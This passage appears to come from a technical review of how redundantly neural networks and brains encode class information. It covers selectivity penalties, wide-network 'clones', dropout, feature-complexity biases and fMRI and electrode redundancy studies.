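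| Basis | Features that are enough | Features to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 | 100 |
| SAE latents | 2 | 2 |
| Directions | 1 | 1 |

Although the layer and its class information are the same in every row, the units are completely redundant and the latents are not redundant at all. Removing either latent makes half the cats unrecognisable.

Even among SAEs, the basis can vary from one training run to another. Aparin and colleagues trained a second SAE on the same HuBERT activations from a different random start and looked for latents that fired on mostly the same frames as those in the first. In the final layer, 3,164 of the 6,144 latents (about half) had a match. In the first layer only 419 (7%) did, so two researchers who trained separate SAEs on that layer would rank largely different features.

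## Training networks to be more or less redundant

Researchers mostly apply ablation, probes and sparse autoencoders to trained networks. These methods can show what happens when a unit is missing, but not whether the network had to encode the class that way. Other experiments change the training so that the network learns a different encoding, then measure the effect.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) give another reason to intervene during training. Disabling one unit can miss a property that several units share, but a change in training can act on all of them at once.

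### Penalising selective units

Leavitt and Morcos used the selectivity index from the 2018 dispute, which compares a unit's mean activation for its strongest class with its mean for the other classes. They added the average index to the training loss:

loss = −Σ_c y_c log ŷ_c − α × μ_SI

The first term is the cross-entropy, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability the network gives to class c. In the second term, μ_SI is the index averaged over the units in each convolutional layer and then over the layers, so wide layers do not count more than narrow ones. Training minimises the loss, so a negative α makes units less selective and a positive α makes them more selective. The table shows the effect of negative α on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

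| Network | Data | Fall in mean selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 2.5 | none |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | by a factor of about 20 | fell by about 2% |
| VGG16-like | CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 5 | fell by 0.5% |
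| VGG16-like | CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 10 | fell by about 1% |

A unit with a selectivity index of 0.35 responds about 2.1 times as strongly to its strongest class as to the other classes on average. At 0.12, the ratio is only about 1.3. Leavitt and Morcos also trained networks to be more selective, and even the smallest increase lowered ResNet18's accuracy. At α = 5, accuracy fell to about 25%. Units that never fire became more common in ResNet20, but they don't explain its loss of accuracy, because accuracy also fell with a type of unit that cannot go permanently silent.

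A network can therefore classify well without units that respond mainly to one class. Together, its units may still carry a lot of class information. If each of the hundred voters in the first section is active on 60% of cats and 40% of dogs, its selectivity index is only 0.2, but their majority vote is nearly always right. Accuracy alone can't show whether such an encoding is redundant. To test that, an experimenter would have to remove units from the low-selectivity networks and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop in ordinary networks.

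A network could also satisfy the penalty without changing its encoding much. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, and training adds 10 to its output for every picture. Its selectivity index falls from 1 to 0.048, but it still detects cats perfectly, and the next layer can subtract the constant. Rotating the activations could also move the selectivity from single units to combinations of units.

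Leavitt and Morcos tested for such changes in two ways. First, they used a measure that ignores rotations and added constants, and found that penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from penalised networks with different random starts. Second, they searched each layer for the most selective set of perpendicular directions, subtracting each direction's minimum before computing its index. Selectivity along these directions fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. The penalty therefore did more than hide selectivity from the index, but near the output the class may have remained just as easy to read from combinations of units.

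The 2-point gain in ResNet18 is harder to explain. It may come from spreading class information over more units, or the penalty may limit memorisation, as many other penalties do. Leavitt and Morcos caution that their results cover only convolutional networks trained to classify images.

### Widening the network

A wider layer can hold either more distinct features or more repetitions of the same ones. To find out which happens, *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021) compared families of trained networks that differed in width. For CIFAR-10, the number of channels was scaled throughout a Wide-ResNet-28, giving last hidden layers of 16 to 512 units. Doubling that layer from 64 to 128 units raised accuracy from 93.4% to 95.2%, while doubling it from 256 to 512 raised accuracy only from 95.9% to 96.1%.

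They then took the widest networks and kept only a random set of units, called a *chunk*, in the last hidden layer. They set the other units to zero and did not retrain anything, so this is a keep-only test with a fixed readout and random units instead of top-ranked ones. They drew 500 random chunks of each size. Above a certain size, a chunk did about as well on test pictures as a whole network trained at the chunk's width.

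The table gives the approximate size at which chunks still classified almost all the training pictures correctly. The last column is an estimate of how many numbers are needed to describe how the layer's activations vary.

| Task | Units in the layer | Units in a sufficient chunk | Estimated dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even digit | 512 | 50 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 100 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 200 | 14 |

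Doimo and colleagues call chunks of at least this size *clones*. The CIFAR-10 layer divides into about five of them. To test how similar the clones are, the researchers used linear regression to predict the whole layer's activations from one chunk. When the chunk was large enough, the prediction explained nearly all the variance. The remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between units, so the researchers describe the clones as versions of one representation that differ by small, independent noise.

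This is good evidence that no large chunk holds substantial information that another lacks, but it doesn't show that individual units are copies. In the randomly rotated, fully collapsed layer from the theory section, any 50 random units can reconstruct the other 462, although no unit duplicates another. With a little independent noise added to each unit, that layer would give much the same result as the CIFAR-10 layer. The clones are thus interchangeable groups whose individual units may be copies or different mixtures of the same signals.

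The remaining noise may also contain some class information. If one unit responds faintly to whiskers and no other unit does, that response will be uncorrelated with everything else and look like noise. To rule this out, one would have to test whether the residuals predict the class.

As further evidence for clones, Doimo and colleagues cite how fast the error rate falls as chunks grow. It approaches that of an ensemble of 20 of the widest networks, and the difference shrinks roughly as 1/√w, where w is the number of units in the chunk. The error of an average of w independent measurements shrinks at the same rate, but the misclassification rate need not. Small random errors in the class scores turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. If pictures are spread smoothly across the boundary between classes, these changes largely cancel, and the difference shrinks as 1/w. The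 regression is therefore stronger evidence for clones than the fall in error rate.

### When clones appear

Clones did not form when Doimo and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network without weight decay. Chunks no longer followed the 1/√w curve, and their residuals stayed correlated. This fits the earlier calculation that weight decay favours a hundred small weights over one large one.

The network must also be able to fit its training data perfectly. During training on CIFAR-10, the correlations between residuals fell until about epoch 160, when the full network stopped making mistakes on the training images. Over the next 20 epochs, chunks of 128 and 256 units also reached zero training error. The error on new images fell slightly in the same period, then levelled off.

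On ImageNet, even a ResNet50 with 8,192 units in its last hidden layer, four times the usual number, misclassified about 8% of the training images. It had no clones, and even chunks of 4,096 units could not reconstruct the rest of the layer well. This is compatible with the diffused redundancy that Nanda and colleagues found in ResNet50, because they tested tasks with far fewer classes and refitted the readout.

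Doimo and colleagues found that widening only the last layer of a narrow network left its test error on CIFAR-10 about the same. When they instead widened the earlier layers and kept the last one at 128 units, 16 random units from that last layer were enough to fit the training set almost perfectly. Widening the rest of a network can therefore make a layer more redundant without adding units to it, so the number of units in a layer is a poor guide to its redundancy.

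### What dropout penalises

Besides disabling a random fraction D of the units at each training step, dropout usually divides the remaining activations by 1 − D to keep the average score unchanged. If it acts on the last hidden layer, the score s_c varies from step to step with variance

D/(1 − D) × Σ_j (w_cj h_j)²

Each term in the sum is the square of a unit's contribution. With a squared-error loss, the expected loss equals the loss without dropout plus this variance, so dropout penalizes large contributions. With cross-entropy, the effect is similar, but the equality doesn't hold exactly.

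If the dropout rate D is 0.5 and the evidence for "cat" must add 2.0 to the score, the variance is 4 when one unit contributes all of it and 0.04 when a hundred units contribute 0.02 each. Like weight decay, dropout therefore favours many small contributions. But the variance is the same whether the hundred units are copies of one detector or respond to a hundred different parts of the cat.

The measured effects of dropout are mixed. It appeared to protect the MNIST networks that Morcos and colleagues trained on shuffled labels, but it hardly changed diffused redundancy in the ResNet50s of Nanda and colleagues. One possible reason is that the MNIST test used a fixed readout, while the ResNet50 test used a refitted one. Dropout may train later layers to rely on more units without much changing the information those units carry. The networks and tasks also differed, which could explain the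 mixed results instead.

Dropout isn't necessary for redundancy either, since Doimo and colleagues point out that their clones form without it.

### Two cues for the same label

A network trained on pictures with redundant evidence for the label does not necessarily encode that evidence redundantly. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) controlled the shape, colour and texture of objects in pictures. In some training sets, two of these properties each determined the label. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so a network could classify perfectly from shape or colour alone.

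The researchers trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on these sets, then fitted linear probes for each property. In both networks, one property was always much easier to recover than the other. Colour was easier to recover than shape, and shape easier than texture, as in untrained networks. In two layers of AlexNet trained on matching shape and colour, shape was harder to recover than before training, even though shape predicted the label perfectly.

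Properties that a network doesn't use are often still partly recoverable. When only one property determined the label, probes for the other properties did worse on the trained network than on an untrained one, but better than guessing. Low-ranked units may therefore carry class information that the network never learned to use.

In another experiment, the unused information was almost completely lost. Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network inputs of 32 on-off values that contained two cues to the label. A single linear layer could compute the easy cue, but the hard one was based on exclusive-or and needed several layers. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time in every training set, while the easy cue's reliability varied. When the easy cue matched the label 80% of the time, the network still relied mainly on it, even though the hard cue was more reliable.

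Probes could recover the easy cue fairly well even when it was unrelated to the label, but recovered the hard one reliably only when the network used it. Non-linear probes did little better. However, a probe could recover the value of a single input with about 80% accuracy even when the cue it belonged to did not predict the label. The last hidden layer therefore kept some information about the hard cue's inputs without keeping the cue itself. Whether low-ranked features carry an unused cue may depend on how much computation the cue requires.

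### Equal importance, unequal variance

Features that a network uses can also differ greatly in how much they affect its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two independent properties of a list of binary inputs, with a separate output for each. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and because the properties were independent, neither could replace the other.

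In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one about 5%. Most units responded to the easy property, and even units that carried information about the hard one usually varied more with the easy one. A researcher who labelled each unit by its strongest response would miss much of the information about the hard property.

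Ranking components by variance also misses the hard property. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two principal components with the most variance, the network still identified the easy property perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance. When they removed the top components instead, the hard property was better preserved.

The final layer can make up for a small variance with a large weight. Suppose the easy property shifts the activations by 3 in either direction from their mean, and the hard one shifts them by 1. Their variances are 9 and 1. If the weights are 1 and 3, each property changes its own score by 3 in either direction, so they tie in a ranking by contribution. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network uses both properties. They could reverse the network's output for one property on every input, without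 changing its output for the other, by shifting the activations along the first property's direction. The hard property needed a smaller shift.

Part of the gap comes from the order in which the network learns the properties. Training it on the hard property first narrowed the gap, and the gap disappeared when the researchers also counted all the patterns of the four inputs from which a network can compute that property. Properties present in 10% of the training data also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the networks learned both perfectly.

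Some of this effect is arithmetic. If a property is present in a fraction p of inputs and shifts the activations by a fixed distance, the variance it contributes is proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 for a property present in half of inputs, 0.09 for one present in a tenth, and 0.001 for one class in a thousand. A direction that perfectly detects one ImageNet class can therefore rank very low by variance.

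The pattern has exceptions. For pictures of single objects, shape explained more variance than colour in ResNets, although the networks learned colour first. In the small networks trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout, the hard property explained slightly more variance than the easy one. So low variance is not a reliable sign of a complex property either.

*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) examined over 10,000 features of a larger network, an ImageNet model, and found that its decisions depended more on simple features than on complex ones, which tended to appear later in training. If simple features also have more variance in this network, ranking features by variance will match their importance better than in the small networks, where the researchers made simple and complex features equally important.

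A feature's variance may not reflect its importance, which affects several methods that do not explicitly rank features. Lampinen and colleagues point out that SAEs are trained to minimise squared reconstruction error, which favours high-variance features. An SAE that explains 95% of the variance could miss the hard property entirely. The regressions between clones have the same weakness because they also measure success by the share of variance explained.

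## The same test on brain recordings

Neuroscientists were removing top-ranked responses in 2001, well before such tests became common in artificial networks. They wanted to know whether the brain recognises a face in one specialised area or by a pattern of strong and weak responses across a wide stretch of cortex, which is the grandmother-cell contrast on the scale of whole regions. They removed the responses from the scanner data, not from the brain, and checked what a decoder could still learn from the rest. Like a refitted probe, this can show that weak responses carry class information, but not that the brain uses or needs them.

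### Leaving out the strongest responses

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called *voxels*. In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) scanned six people looking at faces, houses, cats, bottles, scissors, shoes, chairs and scrambled pictures. They analysed voxels on the underside of the temporal lobe whose responses differed significantly between categories.

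They divided each person's scans into two halves and subtracted each voxel's average over all the categories. To tell faces from shoes, they correlated the face pattern in one half with the face pattern and the shoe pattern in the other. They counted the identification as correct if the face pattern correlated more strongly with the other face pattern than with the shoe pattern, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

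For the removal test, they dropped every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories in either half of the data. fMRI also blurs signals between neighbouring voxels, so a weak voxel may only repeat the signal of a strong one beside it. To account for this, they ran the test again with the neighbours of the dropped voxels removed too. They also did the reverse, using only the voxels that responded most strongly to one category or group of categories.

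| Voxels used | Approximate share of the cortex tested | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 96% |
| Without those that respond most to either category | 67% | 94% |
| Without those and their neighbours | 42% | 92% |
| Only those that respond most to houses | 42% | 93% |
| Only those that respond most to small objects | 30% | 94% |
| Only those that respond most to faces | 14% | 83% |
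| Only those that respond most to cats | 11% | 85% |

Blur between adjacent voxels therefore explains little of the result, unless it extends beyond one voxel. Simple properties of the photographs, such as brightness, don't explain it either. In older data on faces, houses and chairs, Haxby and colleagues matched responses to photographs with responses to line drawings and identified the correct category 96% of the time, again without the voxels that responded most to either category.

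The test is milder than it sounds, because it drops a voxel only if the voxel responds most strongly to one of the two categories being compared. Suppose a voxel responds at 1.0 to chairs, 0.9 to shoes and 0.2 to faces. It stays in the comparison of shoes with faces, although it separates them very well. Weak responses can also be informative. If a voxel usually responds at 0.8 and drops to 0.1 for faces, that drop indicates a face as clearly as a large response in another voxel, and the correlation gives both the same weight. So the experiment shows that class information extends well beyond the voxels that prefer the class, but not that the voxels worst at telling two categories apart still carry information about them.

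### Decodable but perhaps unused

Haxby and colleagues concluded that small responses are an integral part of how the brain represents an object. The usual objection is that a decoder may find information the brain doesn't use. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* gives the example of the retina, which has information about everything in view. A powerful decoder could therefore classify pictures from retinal recordings, even though classifying pictures isn't the retina's main purpose.

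One way to look for evidence that the brain uses a pattern is to compare decoding with behaviour. If people rely on a pattern to judge a shape, the pattern should be easier to decode on trials where they judge correctly. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* reports that Williams and colleagues made this comparison and concluded that task performance draws on only some of the fMRI patterns. *Decoding the Brain* describes the study as one of the earliest signs that behaviour doesn't reflect all decodable information. It also describes a match between decoding and behaviour as fairly weak evidence that the brain uses a pattern. Attention may improve a person's answers and also make patterns clearer everywhere, including in areas that play no part in the answer.

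Brain injuries come closer to ablation with a fixed readout. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces after an injury (*prosopagnosia*), which is hard to explain if information about faces is spread over the whole region and the brain can use all of it. Haxby and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but point out that these injuries tend to be large and that nobody had shown that damage to the small face-preferring area was the critical part. Their experiment also tested whether a picture shows a face, whereas people with prosopagnosia have trouble telling one face from another.

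Cowell and Cottrell (2013), in *What Evidence Supports Special Processing for Faces?*, repeated the removal test on 100 small artificial networks trained on six of the original categories. Each network had a grid of units in which neighbours learned to respond to similar pictures, so patches that responded most strongly to faces or houses formed without anyone designing them. The average score was 85.0% with all the category-selective units and 85.2% without the units that responded most to either category.

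These scores are probabilities that Cowell and Cottrell calculated from the size of the difference between the correlations, not error rates. They used this method because the networks produced so little noise that simply comparing the correlations gave 100% every time. By their formula, 85% corresponds to a within-category correlation about 0.87 higher than the between-category one, and removing the preferred units left that difference about the same.

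The same networks reproduced a finding that other researchers took as evidence for specialised face processing. The 30 units most selective for faces were better at identifying faces than other categories, and no other category's top 30 had such an advantage. Since the networks contain no face module, Cowell and Cottrell argue that this pattern in fMRI data is not evidence of a face module in the brain.

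### Masking most of the voxels at random

Lin, Sprague and Singh (2022) removed far more of the signal in *Redundancy and dependency in brain activities*. They used fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs of natural scenes. They worked mainly with data from one person, covering 15,724 voxels at the back of the brain, and checked the results on two others. They masked voxels by setting their values to zero. One model reconstructed the activity of every voxel from the unmasked ones. Another, a three-layer network, predicted which of 171 kinds of thing, such as people, cars or sky, appeared in the photograph.

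Both models performed about as well as before until 80–90% of the voxels were removed, and their performance fell most steeply after 95%. With only 16 voxels left, the rebuilt activity still had an average correlation of 0.113 with the real activity.

As with random subsets of a network's units, the unmasked voxels include some of the most informative ones, so the test provides little evidence about low-ranked voxels. Blur matters much more here than in the 2001 experiment, because a random mask leaves unmasked voxels everywhere. Inside a solid block, each voxel touches 26 others. With 90% of voxels masked, about 94% still have at least one unmasked neighbour. This falls to 74% with 95% masked and 23% with 99% masked. The real figures are lower because the cortex is a folded sheet, but blur alone could keep the rebuilt activity accurate up to roughly the point where Lin and colleagues saw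 it collapse.

Their own control is consistent with this. When they masked nearby voxels together, performance fell more steadily, and the voxels at the two ends of a masked stretch were easier to reconstruct than those in the middle. They call this local redundancy. Neighbouring neurons may carry similar signals, or the scanner may mix the signals of neurons that differ, and masking cannot distinguish these two explanations. They could also predict a voxel's activity from the matching position in the other half of the brain, so not all the redundancy is local. Scanner blur can hardly explain this, except near the midline.

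Lin and colleagues also masked whole regions that respond most strongly to faces and bodies. The classifier detected people almost as well as before, and they suggest that it relied on early visual areas. Early visual areas hold a detailed record of the picture, as the retina does, and a three-layer network can learn by itself to find people in such a record. It may also learn from things that tend to appear in photographs with people. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that early visual areas hold a second copy of what the face region computes.

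### Five hundred voxels

In another fMRI experiment, a decoder did little better than guessing the class after the top-ranked voxels were removed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Reproducibility and Discriminability of Brain Patterns of Semantic Categories*, showed nine men pictures of old and young faces, played them the spoken words for "old people" and "young people", or did both at once. For each person, they selected the 1,500 voxels that responded most clearly to the stimuli, whatever the category, and ranked them by their weights in a sparse linear model of the category. They then removed the top 500 and decoded from the rest.

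Li and colleagues chose the number 500 because it had this effect, so it is not a finding about the brain. There was also little accuracy to lose. When picture and word agreed, decoding from the 500 selected voxels was right only 61–64% of the time, depending on which recordings were used to select them. Each person contributed 80 such trials, or 720 in all, so an average of 52% or 53% after the removal would be hard to distinguish from chance. And with 60 training trials, no decoder could reliably combine hundreds of very weak cues.

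The selected voxels may still be highly redundant with one another. Li and colleagues fitted their model many times on random subsets of voxels, so near copies that a single sparse fit might have dropped could receive weight in different rounds and all end up in the top 500. If 50 of the 500 would have done as well, the class information was redundant by a factor of ten. Finding out would require a keep-only test with smaller sets. Some of the 500 may also be noise, as the researchers concede for several voxels in the cerebellum, in which case fewer than 500 carried class information.

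The result may differ from the 2001 one because the two experiments removed different kinds of voxels. Both removed about a third, but Li and colleagues removed the voxels that best separated the two categories, while Haxby and colleagues removed those that responded most strongly to one of the categories and kept many that separated them well. Old and young faces are also much more alike than faces and houses, and Li and colleagues decoded single trials instead of averages over half the scans.

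### Learning that increased redundancy

Electrodes avoid the blur of fMRI because they record individual neurons or small groups of them. In *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) recorded from V4, an intermediate visual area, while two monkeys learned to judge the orientation of a noisy moving pattern. The monkeys chose between horizontal and vertical in one task and between the two diagonals in the other. The pattern lasted 1.6 seconds, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. Training took weeks, and the analysis used 17 to 55 recorded units for each monkey and task.

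They measured redundancy with linear Fisher information, which was described in the theory section:

I_redundancy = I_shuffle − I_real

I_real is the information in the responses as recorded. I_shuffle is the information after the trials are shuffled separately for each unit, so that each unit keeps its own preference and noise but no longer shares that noise with the others. If the units' noise is independent, shuffling changes nothing and redundancy is zero. If every unit has one exact duplicate, including its noise, half the information is redundant.

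Redundancy was close to zero at the start of training. It rose in both monkeys and both tasks, until about half of each unit's information was shared with other recorded units. By the formula for correlated noise, 55 equally informative units with the same preference reach 50% redundancy at a correlation of only 0.019. The average correlation between units didn't change consistently with training, so the increase in redundancy must come from noise that resembles a change of orientation. Only this kind of noise still causes decoding errors however many such units the decoder reads.

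Most theories had predicted that learning would instead remove shared noise to make the code more efficient. Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to feedback. In their account, a neuron's activity in the visual cortex represents an estimate of what is in the picture, based on both the incoming evidence and expectations from higher areas. Once the monkey knows the task, a decision area combines the evidence from many neurons into an estimate of the orientation and sends it back to all of them. Each neuron's activity then includes some of the information from the others, along with their errors.

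Several results fit this account. Individual units became more informative with training. The information in the recorded group also rose in three of the four cases, so redundancy didn't grow at the expense of information. In late training, redundancy was higher during the task than when the monkey watched the same patterns passively on the same day, again in three of the four cases. Permanent rewiring of the path from the eye would have affected both conditions. Redundancy also grew within a single trial, over tens to hundreds of milliseconds, as evidence accumulated.

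In a simulation with 256 neurons, feedback slightly lowered the total information but raised the amount in small subsets, with the smallest subsets gaining the most. This could explain why a single neuron can carry about as much information as the whole animal appears to have, which is an old puzzle. It also means that an accurate decoder applied to a few neurons may be using information that those neurons received from others.

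Redundancy was higher among the more informative half of the units than among the rest. But when Liu and colleagues ranked the units by how informative they were during passive viewing, the two halves hardly differed in redundancy. The evidence that top-ranked neurons are the most redundant therefore depends on how the neurons are ranked.

### What carries over to a feedforward classifier

A voxel is a poor counterpart to a unit in an artificial network because it pools several million neurons. If 2% of those neurons respond only to faces and the rest prefer houses, the voxel responds weakly to faces but still contains tens of thousands of face-selective neurons. A decoder can therefore identify faces from weakly responding voxels even if every weakly responding neuron is uninformative. In an artificial network, experimenters can rank single units, read their outgoing weights and disable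 them, so they don't have to infer from decoding whether the network uses the information in those units.

The redundancy that Liu and colleagues measured also differs from the kind a removal test detects. The hundred independent voters from the first section have zero redundancy by Liu and colleagues' measure, although any fifty do nearly as well as all of them. An ordinary trained classifier has no noise from trial to trial, since the same picture always produces the same activations, as Cowell and Cottrell note of their networks. An experimenter could instead shuffle each unit's activations among different pictures of cats, but that would measure shared effects of pose, lighting and background.

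The feedback explanation doesn't transfer to a feedforward classifier, because later layers can't send anything back while the network processes a picture. Training does send error signals backwards, but only to adjust the weights, and afterwards the network has no separate states for performing a task and passively viewing. Redundancy can still grow during training, as it did in the wide networks that formed clones, but that growth depended on weight decay and spare width. A network with loops would be a closer artificial parallel. Liu and colleagues point to work by Chadwick and colleagues on a recurrent network, where connections within the layer spread information among the units in a mathematically similar way.
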